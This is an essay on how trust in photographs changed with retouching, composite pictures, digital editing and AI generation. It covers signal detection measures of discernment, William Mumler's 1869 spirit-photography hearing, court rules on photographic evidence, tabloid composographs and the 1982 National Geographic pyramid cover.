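# How quickly public trust in photographs adjusted to retouching, Photoshop and AI-generated images

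## What trust in a photograph is and how to measure a change in it

Retouching, which means altering a photograph by hand or by software after taking it, is almost as old as photography. Photographers were exhibiting retouched prints by the 1850s, according to the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023). Nineteenth-century photographers also combined parts of several negatives into composite photographs, often to put a properly exposed sky over a landscape. Photoshop brought these techniques to desktop computers around 1990. Since about 2022, anyone has been able to type a description and get an AI-generated image, which a generative model makes wholly or largely by itself. Each technique prompted predictions that people would stop believing pictures. It is hard to establish how much belief changed, and over how many years, partly because writers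 have meant several different things by trust.

At the end of 2025 Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, posted a 20-page presentation on AI-generated content. He wrote that for most of his life he could assume photographs were largely accurate, but that this was no longer true and "it's going to take us years to adapt", as quoted by the technology site TechSpot. Platforms, newsrooms and courts would plan differently for three years than for thirty, and the record of earlier techniques is the closest thing we have to data on which is more likely. But that record helps only if "adapt" means the same thing for 1869, 1994 and 2026.

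### Three meanings of trust

Saying that people trust photographs may mean that they assume pictures in general record real scenes, before looking closely at any one of them. It may also refer to discernment, the ability to tell altered or generated pictures from authentic ones. Often it refers to source-based trust, which is believing a photograph because a particular newspaper or agency ran it, whatever it looks like.

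Skill at spotting fakes, general belief in photographs and trust based on their source can change independently. A picture editor may be bad at spotting a good fake by eye, assume nothing about images that turn up online, and still run an agency's photographs without checking them. Mosseri expects general belief to fall, with people "starting with skepticism", and expects them to rely more on source-based trust by paying more attention to who is sharing a picture. Both changes could happen without anyone getting better at spotting fakes.

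This stems from a disagreement about why photographs were ever believable. The philosopher Regina Rini argues that viewing a recording is rather like seeing for oneself. A photograph can show a stranger in the background whom the photographer never noticed, so viewers need not rely on the photographer's honesty as a jury relies on a witness's. Once convincing fakes exist, viewers do have to rely on that honesty, and they can no longer use recordings as an independent check on testimony. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers always relied on a community of people who take, edit and publish pictures under shared norms. He quotes another philosopher, Dominic Lopes, who saw no catastrophe after cameras went digital because, where photographs serve as evidence, "photo-manipulation is unprofessional, and is punished".

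If Rini is right, belief should drop soon after the public learns that a technique works, but if Habgood-Coote is right, it should depend on how publishers respond to the technique. In that case, the dates when editors wrote and enforced rules matter as much as the release date of any software. Habgood-Coote's account explains less about trust in pictures that reach people's phones without coming from a publisher.

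A reputable source does not always win viewers' trust. Oliver (2018), in *User perspectives of trust*, describes a study in which 87 online workers rated five odd-looking pictures, some of them digitally altered, attributed to a museum, to Facebook or to no one. The workers based their ratings on features of the image, its content, its source and what they already knew, and a reputable source did not consistently make them trust a picture. Since the researchers chose pictures that looked strange, the source may well matter more for ordinary ones. The study also shows that a trust rating can reflect a viewer's opinion of the subject rather than of the photograph. One worker explained a rating of an unaltered photograph of a frilled shark with the words "All wild animals are untrustworthy."

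### Measuring discernment and suspicion

If viewers start calling more pictures fake, they may have learned to spot fakes, or they may have become more willing to call any picture fake, which is general suspicion. Counting the fakes they catch can't distinguish between the two, because both raise the count.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate viewers' skill at spotting fakes from their readiness to call any picture fake. In this theory, each picture looks more or less fake to the viewer. Fakes look faker on average, but some real photographs look faker than some fakes. The viewer sets a threshold and calls every picture above it fake.

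The calculation needs only two proportions. H is the share of fakes that viewers call fake, and F is the share of real photographs that they call fake. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations: 0.50 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 [z(H) + z(F)]

The first number, d', is the distance between the average impressions that fakes and real photographs give. A d' of zero means that viewers are guessing. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive c means that viewers lean towards "real", and a negative c that they lean towards "fake". So d' rises when viewers get better at telling fakes from real photographs, and c falls when they grow more suspicious. Both formulas assume that impressions of fakes and of real photographs vary equally widely.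 *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, by Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, applies the same method to news stories. It counts a real story called real as the hit, so its c has the opposite sign to the one used here, but d' is unaffected.

In a hypothetical example of how the formulas work, viewers judge 1,000 pictures, 50 of them fake, both before and after reading about a scandal over a faked photograph. They call more pictures fake after reading about it.

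| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of fakes called fake (H) | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Share of real photographs called fake (F) | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| d' | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| c | 0.29 | −0.13 |
| Fakes caught, of 50 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Real photographs rejected, of 950 | 190 | 323 |

These viewers have become more suspicious, but their ability to tell fakes from real photographs (d') has not changed. Among the 1,000 pictures in the example, they catch 7.5 more fakes but wrongly reject 133 more real photographs, so their share of right answers falls from 79% to 66%. A laboratory test could easily miss this drop, because if half its pictures were fakes, the share would rise slightly, from 70% to 70.5%. A journalist could also mislead readers by truthfully reporting only that the viewers now catch three fakes in four, up from three in five.

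Recalibration is a change in how readily people believe photographs that brings belief closer to how often photographs are accurate. The invented viewers moved the wrong way, calling 22% of the pictures fake before the scandal and 36% after it, when only 5% were. But if the same viewers saw 1,000 pictures of which 600 were fake, they would call 59% fake after the scandal, up from 44% before it, and judge 714 correctly, up from 680. In that case the extra suspicion is recalibration, even though the viewers are no better at telling real pictures from fake ones. Whether a loss of belief was a correction or an overreaction therefore depends on how many fakes were in circulation, which nobody counted for most of the history of photography.

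The right level of suspicion also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Network Rail halted trains in December 2025 after an AI-generated picture showed severe damage to a bridge in Lancaster. The fake delayed 32 services, but dismissing a real photograph of a broken bridge would have been much worse.

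Their own experiment is a fairly clean example of discernment rising. They showed 32 US government intelligence analysts 40 pictures, some real and some AI-generated, gave them a 30-minute lesson on the usual faults of generated images, and then showed them 40 more. The analysts' d' rose by 0.36. Their c moved 0.12 towards "AI", which is small enough to be chance.

The paper's abstract reports a more striking result, a 14.2-point gain in accuracy on real photographs, but that figure is doubtful. Half the analysts saw one set of pictures before the lesson and another after it, and the other half saw the sets in the opposite order. The 14.2 points come from subtracting one group's gain from the other's, which cancels the lesson's shared effect and leaves mostly the difference in difficulty between the sets. Averaging the two groups' gains, as the d' calculation does, gives about 3 points on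 real photographs and 8 on generated ones. The lesson still seems to have worked, since the analysts caught more fakes without rejecting more real pictures. The paper also describes an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which training raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5. That training probably made people both better at telling real faces from generated ones and more suspicious of faces in general.

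*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) shows how badly the catch rate alone can mislead. The AI model Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96% of the generated portraits, against 85% for human viewers, but it also called 68% of the real photographs AI. These rates give the model a d' of about 1.3, compared with about 2.1 for the people. Among the people, d' fell with age while c stayed near zero for viewers in their twenties through their sixties, so older viewers were worse at the task but no more suspicious or gullible.

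People also report being suspicious. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), 70% of one group of participants and 89% of another said they lean towards "AI-generated" when they cannot decide. These answers describe a habit people think they have, and c cannot be computed from them. People may also be suspicious selectively. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats the tendency to accept whatever fits one's own views as separate from the overall threshold. Someone who rejects only unwelcome photographs, and accepts welcome ones too easily, could have an ordinary c.

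Surveys often ask for ratings, which pose a further problem because average ratings can change while opinions stay the same. Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke (2023), in *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment*, illustrate this with the psychologist Philip Higham's move from Canada to Britain. He found that he was marking essays too generously, because 70% was an average mark in Canada but a first-class one in Britain. He lowered his marks without thinking any less of the essays. Comparing the average ratings for true and fake items does not solve the problem. In the paper's worked model, the gap between the two averages grows from 1.0 to 2.2 points on a seven-point scale only because raters use the ends of the scale more.

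### The adjustment interval and its clocks

The adjustment interval is the number of years from a technique's practical arrival to a specified response, such as a written rule or a measured change in audiences. Practical arrival is the date when working photographers or editors could first use the technique, which may be well after an engineer demonstrated it. The response is harder to date than the arrival because different responses to the same technique come at different times.

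Public alarm tends to come early because a single scandal or demonstration can set it off. In May 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold "spirit photographs" of the dead, the New York World asked who could trust a photograph from then on. In 1985 a magazine cover announced the end of photography as evidence. Written rules are the easiest to date, though they may record what a newsroom already did. Enforcement begins when an organisation first punishes somebody, but a long gap before that can mean either that everyone obeyed or that nobody checked. Only audience behaviour bears directly on recalibration, and changes in it are the hardest to date because someone has to measure the audience at least twice.

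These dates can be decades apart. According to Habgood-Coote, who follows the historian Andie Tucher, American journalists began using "fake" as an insult rather than a neutral trade term in the late 1890s, nearly thirty years after Mumler's trial. A New York tabloid was still printing composite pictures of current events in 1927. Estimates of how long society took to adjust, counted from the trial, could therefore be zero, thirty or nearly sixty years, depending on the date chosen.

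### What evidence exists for each period

For the decades before opinion polling, the evidence is mostly press commentary and court records. These are useful for dating alarm about photographs but are a poor measure of what the public believed. A columnist who asks who can trust a photograph is giving one person's opinion and has a newspaper to sell, and lawyers chose the witnesses who testified in court. Even high sales are weak evidence that people believed a fake. Eugène Appert's faked scenes of atrocities by the Paris Commune sold widely as prints and postcards in the 1870s, but Habgood-Coote grants that it is unclear whether buyers thought they were genuine.

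Surveys of readers about altered news pictures began in the 1990s, but each was run only once. Experiments followed in the 2010s. In *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*, viewers judged original and manipulated photographs one at a time, without seeing the other version of any picture. Unlike earlier evidence, designs like this can yield H and F, and therefore d' and c. But the participants know that some of the pictures are fakes, so they look hard. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) points out that people pay less attention outside the laboratory. The threshold they adopt in a test may therefore differ from the one they use in everyday life.

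Speed is a change divided by the time it took, and a one-off survey measures only the level of trust at one time. If 40% of readers in 1994 had told a pollster that they doubted news photographs, belief might have collapsed after Photoshop's release, or the public might have doubted news photographs at the same rate since 1950. Asking people whether they trust pictures less than they used to doesn't solve this problem, because the answers depend on how well they remember their own beliefs. Two surveys give a rate only if pollsters ask comparable samples the same question, and no known survey has done that for photographs across these decades.

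Repeated experiments are hard to compare because the fakes change along with the viewers. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection "a moving target" for this reason. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults identify images from early versions of the generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. That drop reflects changes in the generators and could occur without any change in the viewers. To find out whether viewers have changed, researchers would have to show the same pictures to new samples of people some years apart, whereas testing whether viewers are keeping up with the generators would require new fakes each time.

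## Faked photographs before computers, 1860s to 1930s

Photographers were among the first to object to altered photographs. Habgood-Coote recounts that when retouched portraits began to appear in exhibitions, occasionally beside the untouched originals, photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out of their shows. He draws on *Faking It*, the curator Mia Fineman's book of a 2012 exhibition at the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. She argues that photographers were practising nearly every kind of alteration now associated with Photoshop long before the software existed. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, sponsored the exhibition and had an interest in that argument, but the early examples are real.

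Retouchers worked on the negative with pencils and brushes. A negative reverses light and dark, so a wrinkle appears in it as a thin clear line, and pencilling over that line makes the wrinkle print paler. Purists hated retouching, and one wrote in 1872 that he viewed it "not only with regret, but disgust". But sitters wanted it, and by 1897 the portraitist W. J. Hickmott was telling colleagues that there was "no use in trying to do away with retouching", since customers paid for their pictures and had a right to say how they should look. Tucher (2017), in *I believe in faking*, quotes both men. The societies' attempt to set a rule therefore failed, at least for portraits, and a great many people learned from the portraits in their own homes that photographs could be flattering.

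### William Mumler's spirit photographs

In the early 1860s William Mumler began selling portraits in Boston that showed a pale, blurred figure near the sitter. He said these figures were spirits of the dead.

The usual explanation is multiple exposure. Photographers of the time used glass plates coated with light-sensitive chemicals. A plate records all the light that reaches it before development, so exposing it twice puts both scenes in the picture, one over the other. If the first exposure is short, it leaves a faint figure that the second scene shows through. The photographer Oscar Mason later demonstrated a variant that needed only one sitting. He copied a figure onto a small transparent piece of mica, mounted it on a stick and put it inside the camera, so that its image fell on the plate along with the sitter's.

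The principle was publicly known. According to Rorotoko's *The Strange Case of William Mumler, Spirit Photographer* (2009), the art photographer Oscar Rejlander was using double exposure in the same period, and people were buying ghost pictures for the stereoscope as an amusement. Mumler still found plenty of believers in a country mourning its Civil War dead. Spiritualists, who held that the dead communicate with the living, hailed his portraits as scientific evidence, as Getty's *The Man Who Photographed Ghosts* describes, and Mary Todd Lincoln sat for one. National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'* reports that his first serious trouble came when a former client recognised a "spirit" in someone else's portrait as his own wife, who was alive, and that Mumler then moved to New York.

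P. V. Hickey, who worked for the New York World and belonged to a photographers' society, sat for Mumler there and complained to the mayor. According to the blog Shades of the Departed (2008), Mumler charged Hickey $10, city marshal Joseph Tooker then had his own portrait taken, and when Hickey sat again, the "spirit" in his new pictures had Tooker's face. The authorities arrested Mumler in 1869 for obtaining money "by trick and device".

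The preliminary hearing lasted seven days. The prosecutors did not know how Mumler made his pictures, and the judge, Justice Dowling, had refused to order the seizure of his equipment. So the prosecutors set out to show that ordinary photographers could produce the same effect while a suspicious customer watched. Hull, in *New York Correspondence*, a letter to the Philadelphia Photographer that year, reports that Mason fooled at least six people, one of whom understood photography. Abraham Bogardus, another photographer, fooled the showman P. T. Barnum. All of these sitters knew to expect a trick and watched the whole process, starting with the cleaning of the glass, and all swore that they had failed to spot it.

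Hull also noticed that in one picture, the ghost's face was shadowed on the opposite side from the sitter's, which could not happen if both had stood in the same light. Mumler's side answered that spirits give off their own light. Hull replied that the ghost should then have had no shadow at all, just as a lamp flame has none.

The defence relied on satisfied customers. Paul Bremond testified that he had a picture of his daughter, who had died in 1863 after promising to return to him if she could. According to the blog Weird Historian, William Slee, a photographer from Poughkeepsie, said that Mumler had made spirit photographs in Slee's gallery and that Slee had no idea how.

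Dowling let Mumler go. He said he was "morally convinced" that there had been trickery and fraud, but that the prosecution had not proved how Mumler did it. Hull, who had campaigned against Mumler, was furious. He objected that the hearing only had to establish probable cause to send the case further, and that courts convicted murderers without knowing every detail of the killing. Hull was hardly neutral, but his objection was reasonable. Mumler went back to spirit photography, though he never recovered from the $3,000 cost of his defence, according to the American Museum of Photography's *The Mumler Mystery*.

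The sitters' testimony does not fit very well with reading the case as a trial of photography, between believers who trusted the camera and sceptics who had learned better. Hull describes a man who failed to recognise his wife in the blur behind him until a well-known believer told him it looked like her. He then swore to the likeness. Tucher thinks many sitters chose to trust their imaginations and emotions over the experts. They might have been quite hard to fool with a faked photograph of something that mattered less to them, such as a horse race. Habgood-Coote says the pictures seem to have convinced a significant portion of the public, which may be true, but nobody counted how many people believed in them.

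### The press alarms of 1869 and 1897

The World published its column on the untrustworthiness of photographs on 4 May 1869, after the case had collapsed. Hickey, who worked for the paper, had started the prosecution. The columnist was less worried about ghosts than about someone faking a picture of the famous preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's arms, which would ruin his reputation and confuse future historians. People had treasured photographs because they believed photographs could not lie, the columnist wrote, but now "they may be made to lie with a most deceiving exactness".

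In 1897 a writer in the New-York Tribune argued that the old saying that photographs do not lie had to join "the growing host of exploded notions" (quoted in PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs*, 2025). The writer mainly objected to portrait retouching, which served the "inordinately vain".

If the World's columnist was right about the public in 1869, the Tribune's columnist would have had little left to debunk 28 years later. Perhaps belief had dipped and recovered, but more likely the saying had become a cliché that journalists enjoyed attacking. In 1899, two years after the Tribune's column, a former president of the Photographers' Association of America told its members that the public now regarded the camera's work as "the embodiment of the truth". He had a trade to promote, and neither he nor the columnists had surveyed viewers.

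People's purchases are slightly better evidence. Customers who ordered retouched portraits knew that photographers altered pictures, and there were enough of them that the purists lost. Tucher argues that people in the period thought photographs in general were especially close to the truth, while understanding that any particular one might be flattering, artistic or a joke. If so, their trust in photographs in general already didn't depend on trusting each picture, and they could keep repeating the saying however many fakes were exposed.

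Some people acted on the fear that others would be fooled. In 1911, shops in Washington sold tourists composite photographs showing them beside President Taft, until a US attorney stopped the sales. The next year, the authorities found a similar picture on a man wanted for human trafficking, who had reportedly used it to gain his victims' trust. If the reports were right, those victims are among the few people of the time known to have believed a particular faked photograph.

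On 29 July 1912 Senator Henry Cabot Lodge introduced a bill, drafted by the Justice Department, to ban any "fraudulent or untrue photograph" made or distributed without the approval of the person in it. Offenders would have faced up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000. An inaccurate picture would have been legal if its subject had approved it. The magazine American Photography called the bill "indefensible" because it would expose photographers and publishers to endless blackmailing lawsuits, and Congress never passed it. In September 1912 the Tribune, whose writer had lamented the loss of the honest photograph in 1897, filled a page with faked pictures of the presidential candidates riding animals, including Theodore Roosevelt on a swimming moose. The pictures were jokes, and PetaPixel reports no prosecution or scandal over them.

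### Photographs as evidence in court

Judges had to decide how far to believe photographs when property or someone's life was at stake, so their rulings are better evidence of trust than newspaper columns, though only of judges' trust. Carter (2010), in *Ocular Proof*, traces these rulings in British, American and Canadian courts.

At first, courts accepted photographs as evidence with little resistance. In 1859 the US Supreme Court used photographic copies of signatures and seals to decide that a land grant was a forgery. In an English bigamy case of 1864, the judge told the jury that a photograph of the accused woman's first husband was only another form of the evidence witnesses give from memory. Some lawyers went further. In January 1869, a few months before the Mumler hearing, an author known only as J.A.J. argued in *The Legal Relations of Photographs* that a photograph should count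 for more than an eyewitness because it doesn't depend on fallible memory.

The Mumler case does not seem to have weakened this confidence. Five years later the chief justice of Pennsylvania wrote that photography had won "universal assent to the correctness of its delineations". In 1882 Georgia's chief justice admitted a photograph of a murdered man's slashed throat because it would be "more accurate than the memory of witnesses", as quoted in the magazine Cabinet. Other courts were more cautious. The Supreme Court of Texas ruled in 1877 that photographic copies of documents were only secondary evidence, for use when the originals were unavailable. New York's highest court noted in 1881 that a faithful likeness depended on the operator's skill, the light and the exposure time.

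These worries were more about bad photography than about fraud. Carter finds that early judges seldom discussed what manipulation meant for photographic evidence, even though American courts in the 1870s heard testimony that particular exhibits were blurry, misleading or doctored. Courts settled on the rule that a photograph needed a witness who could swear to its accuracy and be cross-examined about it. According to Carter, judges adopted this rule as they became more aware of manipulation in the 1880s, when legal journals were reprinting warnings such as an 1886 article called "The Photograph as a False Witness".

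The legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin, whose work Carter also discusses, explains the rule differently. Common-law trials depend on spoken testimony, and judges could admit photographs without disturbing that system by treating them like maps and diagrams, which a witness uses to illustrate a point. On her account, judges might well have demanded a witness even if nobody had faked a photograph. Both explanations could be true, but if hers is the main one, the rule is weaker evidence that courts were adjusting to fakery.

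Rini and Habgood-Coote disagree about whether viewers depend on people when they believe a photograph. The courts had in effect decided that they do, with a rule that made somebody answerable for each photograph. John Wigmore, in his influential treatise on evidence at the start of the twentieth century, wrote that a picture with no human being's credit behind it was "mere waste paper". American lawyers had used photographs frequently since the 1880s, according to the University of Virginia's *Photographic Evidence*, and the rule allowed them to continue.

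### Halftone printing and routine alteration

Newspaper readers had no such protection, but for most of the nineteenth century they saw very few photographs. A printing press either puts ink on a spot of paper or leaves it bare, so it cannot print the continuous greys of a photograph, and engravers had to copy photographs by hand as lines. Halftone printing solved this by rephotographing the picture through a fine screen, which breaks it into dots of different sizes. From a reading distance, the dots blend into greys that are darker where the dots are bigger.

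Printers could reproduce photographs as halftones from about 1880, but this became commercially feasible for large newspaper editions only in the early 1890s, according to Keller's *Early Photojournalism*. Even then, many editors and readers preferred drawings. Early halftones were grainy and murky, while an artist could separate the legs of a galloping horse or rearrange a crowd so that readers could see what was happening.

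Editors treated photographs as material to alter before printing. In 1884 the engraver Stephen Horgan wrote that a photograph very rarely had enough "spirit" to print as it was, and that newspapers altered all of them "to a greater or lesser degree". Some of these changes only made up for poor printing, while others were habit, since engravers had been improving pictures for decades and the staff who prepared halftones kept doing it.

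Habgood-Coote backs up Horgan by quoting a photography magazine's editor, who wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'". In Tucher's account, though, the editor was speaking for photographers who defended handwork on their prints as part of the craft, so his remark is weak evidence about newspapers. Tucher also writes that photographs were nearly invisible in the mass daily press throughout the 1880s and 1890s. Readers of daily papers therefore can't have had much practice at coping with faked news photographs. This weakens Habgood-Coote's argument against alarm over deepfakes, which uses this period as evidence that society has coped with widespread faking before.

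### How "fake" became an accusation

Reporters argued about faking before photographers did. Tucher explains that in the mid-1880s American journalists began using "fake" as a cheerful trade term for adding colour to a story. An 1887 article in a journal for writers defended turning a "washed-out blonde" of 23 into a charming brunette of 16, on the grounds that readers would like her better. An 1894 handbook recommended truth in essentials and imagination in everything else. Critics always outnumbered defenders, and by the late 1890s reporters who wanted to be seen as professionals no longer boasted about faking. Even Joseph Pulitzer's sensationalist World hung signs in its newsrooms that read "Accuracy, Accuracy, Accuracy!"

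Some photographers took up the word "fake" just as reporters were dropping it. In 1902 Morris Burke Parkinson told the Photographers' Association of America "I believe in faking", by which he meant improving a picture by any means available, and the audience reportedly applauded loudly. The next year Edward Steichen, a leading art photographer, wrote that every photograph was "a fake from start to finish", because the photographer's choices behind the camera and in the darkroom always affect the print. These photographers wanted people to see them as artists rather than machine operators, and handwork on a print displayed their skill.

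Newspaper photographers, by contrast, needed a reputation for not faking pictures. Smaller cameras and faster shutters let them cover events as they happened, and their selling point over sketch artists was that they had been there. A writer in a photographic annual boasted in 1900 that with a camera there was "no need of 'faking' a picture" of events on the other side of the world. Trade journals began exposing newspapers that cheated. One paper had printed a picture of the wrong burning city. Another had erased a crowd of onlookers so that the King of England seemed to be inspecting a machine gun alone, and a third had paid a young woman ten dollars to hang by the neck for a few seconds as a suicide. A newspaper photographer wrote in a 1905 article that the "better class of papers" never used such pictures.

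Tucher argues that this public rejection of fakes helped turn news photography into a profession. Her evidence comes mainly from magazines and the trade press, so it is better evidence of how photographers wanted to be seen than of what they did in the darkroom. She notes that they attacked the most flagrant fakes but mostly ignored small improvements to a sky or a patch of snow, which nearly everyone made. Nobody has a count of altered news pictures for 1895 and 1910 that would show whether the practice declined. Still, a newspaper that wanted to embarrass a rival could now hold it to a standard that had not existed in 1884.

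The standard did not cover captions, which could make even an unretouched photograph misleading. In December 1913 the New York American published a photograph of children standing in the sea with their arms raised and told readers that Mexican soldiers had made them stand there and shot them in the back. A tourist had taken the picture in British Honduras, where the children were playing in the waves and raised their arms to make a better photograph, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *Time Period*.

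### The Evening Graphic's composographs

The New York Evening Graphic, a tabloid that specialised in crime and sex, broke the new standard most openly in the 1920s. Its staff photographed models re-enacting a scene that no one had photographed, pasted the heads of the real people over those of the models, and then photographed the result for printing. The editors were proud of the method and called it the composograph.

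The Graphic's first famous composite showed a courtroom. According to Wilson's *Digital Ethics in an age of instantaneous publication*, the paper's art director built it from 20 different images after the court had barred photographers. Leonard Rhinelander, a wealthy white New Yorker, was suing to annul his marriage to Alice Jones on the grounds that she had concealed her Black ancestry. The picture reconstructed the scene in which her lawyer had her partly undress so that the jurors could inspect her skin. The trial took place in November 1925, so the picture must date from then. Wilson dates the case to 1924, an easy mistake to make because that was the year the Graphic first appeared and Rhinelander filed his suit.

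Wilson reports that readers loved the picture and that circulation rose from about 60,000 to several hundred thousand. He takes the figures from a work published in 1995, seventy years after the event, and doesn't say when the rise began or ended. The Graphic was also barely a year old and competing in a crowded market, so its circulation would probably have grown somewhat anyway. American Heritage credits a different composograph, from 1926, with attracting 100,000 extra readers. Both numbers are best taken as newspaper lore with some truth behind it, since the pictures evidently sold papers but how many is unknown.

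The sales don't show that readers believed what they saw, either. The 1926 picture showed the film star Rudolph Valentino arriving in heaven and meeting the singer Enrico Caruso. Its buyers can't have thought that a photographer had been present. It is harder to tell what readers made of the courtroom scene, because the event was real and the picture looked like a record of it. Some may have taken it for a news photograph, while others, who knew that the court had kept cameras out, may have enjoyed it as an illustration.

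The Graphic kept producing composographs until it closed in 1932. One series covered the marriage of the middle-aged property developer "Daddy" Browning and the teenage "Peaches". Habgood-Coote writes that manipulation became less common after the 1930s, although it survived in art, satire and propaganda.

### From routine faking to a working norm

How long the press took to adjust depends on what counts as a working norm. By about 1905, the trade press was reporting that leading newspapers professed to reject faked photographs and that other journalists shamed those who used them. If that is enough, the norm took about 20 years to form after Horgan described alteration as universal, or 10 to 15 years from the early 1890s, when halftone became practical for big newspapers. If the norm also had to stop a large city newspaper from openly putting invented scenes on its front page, it took until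 about 1932, nearly 50 years after Horgan's description and about 40 after halftone became practical.

For the serious press, 20 years is the more useful figure, but it probably overstates how long photographers needed to decide whether faking was acceptable. Hardly anyone worked full time as a news photographer in 1884, and those who did around 1900 rejected faking almost as soon as they had a profession to defend. Reporters had already debated the same question for more than a decade, and the photographers could adopt their conclusion. The photographers had no written code, and Tucher describes ridicule in the trade journals as the penalty for breaking the norm.

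## Digital retouching reaches magazines and newspapers, 1982 to 1994

News photographers had adopted a rule against faking around 1900, and by the 1980s it was standard in newsrooms. According to *Photographs that lie* (Lasica, 1989), most American newspapers forbade retouching news photographs, and a photographer who faked one could lose their job. But large newspapers and magazines were also buying computers that could alter a photograph without leaving a visible trace, and people in the business disagreed about how far the old rule applied to their use.

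### Scitex machines and desktop software

The best-known machines came from Scitex, an Israeli company. Its main competitor was Hell, a West German firm that made the Chromacom system. A laser scanner measured the colour at each point of a photograph, and a computer stored the measurements as numbers, one set for each pixel. An operator could then change any pixel on screen.

*Digital Retouching*, by Brand, Kelly and Kinney, the July 1985 cover story of the magazine Whole Earth Review, explains how operators removed people from photographs by "cloning". The operator placed two cursors about an inch apart, and the machine copied the colour under one to the spot under the other. Sweeping the cursors across a group of hikers covered them with the neighbouring sky and mountain. Operators mainly had to avoid cloning a patch that was itself a clone. For the magazine's cover, Brand and Kelly had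 an operator use a Chromacom machine to add flying saucers, made partly from thrift-shop plates, to a photograph of a San Francisco street. Scanning and retouching took six hours on the machine, which cost more than $1 million.

Such systems cost $300,000 to $2 million, according to Lasica. Around 1987 the Ryerson Review of Journalism's *Now You See It, Now You Don't* reported that Canadian firms charged $300 to $400 an hour for the work, and that one magazine had paid $650 to have lip gloss removed from a senator's face. At those prices few publishers would have bought a machine just to improve pictures. They bought the machines to lay out pages quickly and send the pages by satellite to distant printing plants, but the machines could also alter photographs. Sometimes the editors weren't involved. In April 1983 a printing technician working on a photograph for the New York Times Magazine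 filled a gap in a hillside with shrubbery, apparently because he thought it looked better. The Times maintained that it noticed only later.

By 1989 about half a dozen programs, such as Digital Darkroom, let people edit photographs on an $8,000 personal computer, though not yet as well as a Scitex could. Adobe released Photoshop in 1990. Science Musings' *Cameras don't lie but a photograph might* reproduces a July 1991 newspaper column whose writer was already altering family snapshots for fun and had added hair to the top of his own head in a picture.

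Digital retouching therefore has at least two practical starting dates, about 1982 for a rich magazine and about 1990 for a person with a good home computer. Nieman Reports' *Photojournalism Dead?* recounts that the Associated Press issued a written policy on digital alteration in 1990, so the adjustment interval is eight years from the first date and zero from the second.

### The National Geographic pyramid cover

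In February 1982 National Geographic put a camel train and the pyramids of Giza on its cover. The photographer, Gordon Gahan, had taken a horizontal picture, and the staff used a Scitex to move the pyramids closer together so the picture would fit the vertical page. According to the Museum of Hoaxes' *The Case of the Moving Pyramids*, perhaps nobody would have noticed if Gahan hadn't complained.

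The editor, Wilbur Garrett, defended the cover for at least three years. In a February 1985 letter to a reader, which Brand and his co-authors printed, he compared the change to what Gahan would have got by stepping "a few feet" to one side. The comparison is wrong, because so short a step would barely have changed how the pyramids lined up. If one pyramid stood a kilometre from the camera and the other a kilometre and a half, a two-metre step to the side would shift one against the other by about 0.04 of a degree, less than a tenth of the apparent width of the moon. Gahan would have had to walk much further, and that would also have moved the camels in the foreground of the picture.

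Garrett had a better point when he asked whether the camels had been there naturally. Gahan reportedly paid the riders to pass in front of him repeatedly (Bronx Documentary Center, *Gordon Gahan*). The scandal was about the position of the pyramids, though a reader who wanted to know what a visitor to Giza would have seen that day might reasonably care more about the hired camels.

National Geographic's staff were already arguing about digital retouching in 1985. Jan Adkins, the associate art director, told Brand that year that altering the content of pictures was "the death of great photography". A few years later he told Lasica that the staff had at first been "seduced" by the retouching machine, and that the magazine would never again use it to move a wonder of the world or to delete anything unpleasant. Tom Kennedy, who became director of photography after the cover ran, also called it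 a mistake.

Writing as the magazine's editor, Goldberg (2016) gives a shorter account in *How We Spot Altered Pictures*, saying that a "deserved firestorm" followed the cover and "We learned our lesson." That took six or seven years, if Adkins's promise to Lasica marks the end of it, and for the first three the man in charge did not think the magazine had anything to learn. The magazine still published a doctored picture from a contributor in 2010. By 2016 it required photographers on assignment to hand in their raw files, which hold the data from the camera's sensor before any editing.

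### What newspapers changed

Some of the newspaper cases that Lasica lists were arguably worse than the famous pyramid cover. An editor at the Asbury Park Press in New Jersey removed a man from the middle of a news photograph and filled the gap with a cloned section of wall. The paper then banned electronic tampering with news pictures. The Orange County Register won a Pulitzer Prize for its photographs of the 1984 Olympics in Los Angeles, but it had changed the sky in every outdoor shot to a smog-free blue, which could have misled readers about the air the athletes were breathing.

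Standards were looser still for magazine and book covers, because their makers saw a cover partly as packaging. Rolling Stone erased a pistol and holster from a 1985 cover picture of the actor Don Johnson because its editor opposed handguns. The producers of the book *A Day in the Life of California* replaced the whole sky on its jacket and moved a surfboard. Its co-director, David Cohen, told Lasica that he didn't know whether this was right, adding, "All I know is it sells the book better."

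Editors classed pictures that were not meant to record a real scene as photo illustrations, and they assumed that readers could recognise them. That assumption held for a studio shot of a giant truffle, but not for a photograph of a real place with an improved sky, which looked exactly like a news photograph. Lasica feared that readers who found out about a few such pictures would start to doubt every picture on the page.

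These cases don't show how common alteration was, because they are only the ones that someone noticed, confessed to or boasted about. Kelly later recalled in *The End of Video as Evidence of Anything* that publishers mostly didn't admit to altering pictures.

### The forecasts and how they turned out

Forecasters of the period predicted both what computers would be able to do and what people would believe, often in the same sentence. Their predictions about computers are easy to check and mostly came true, but those about belief are much harder to check.

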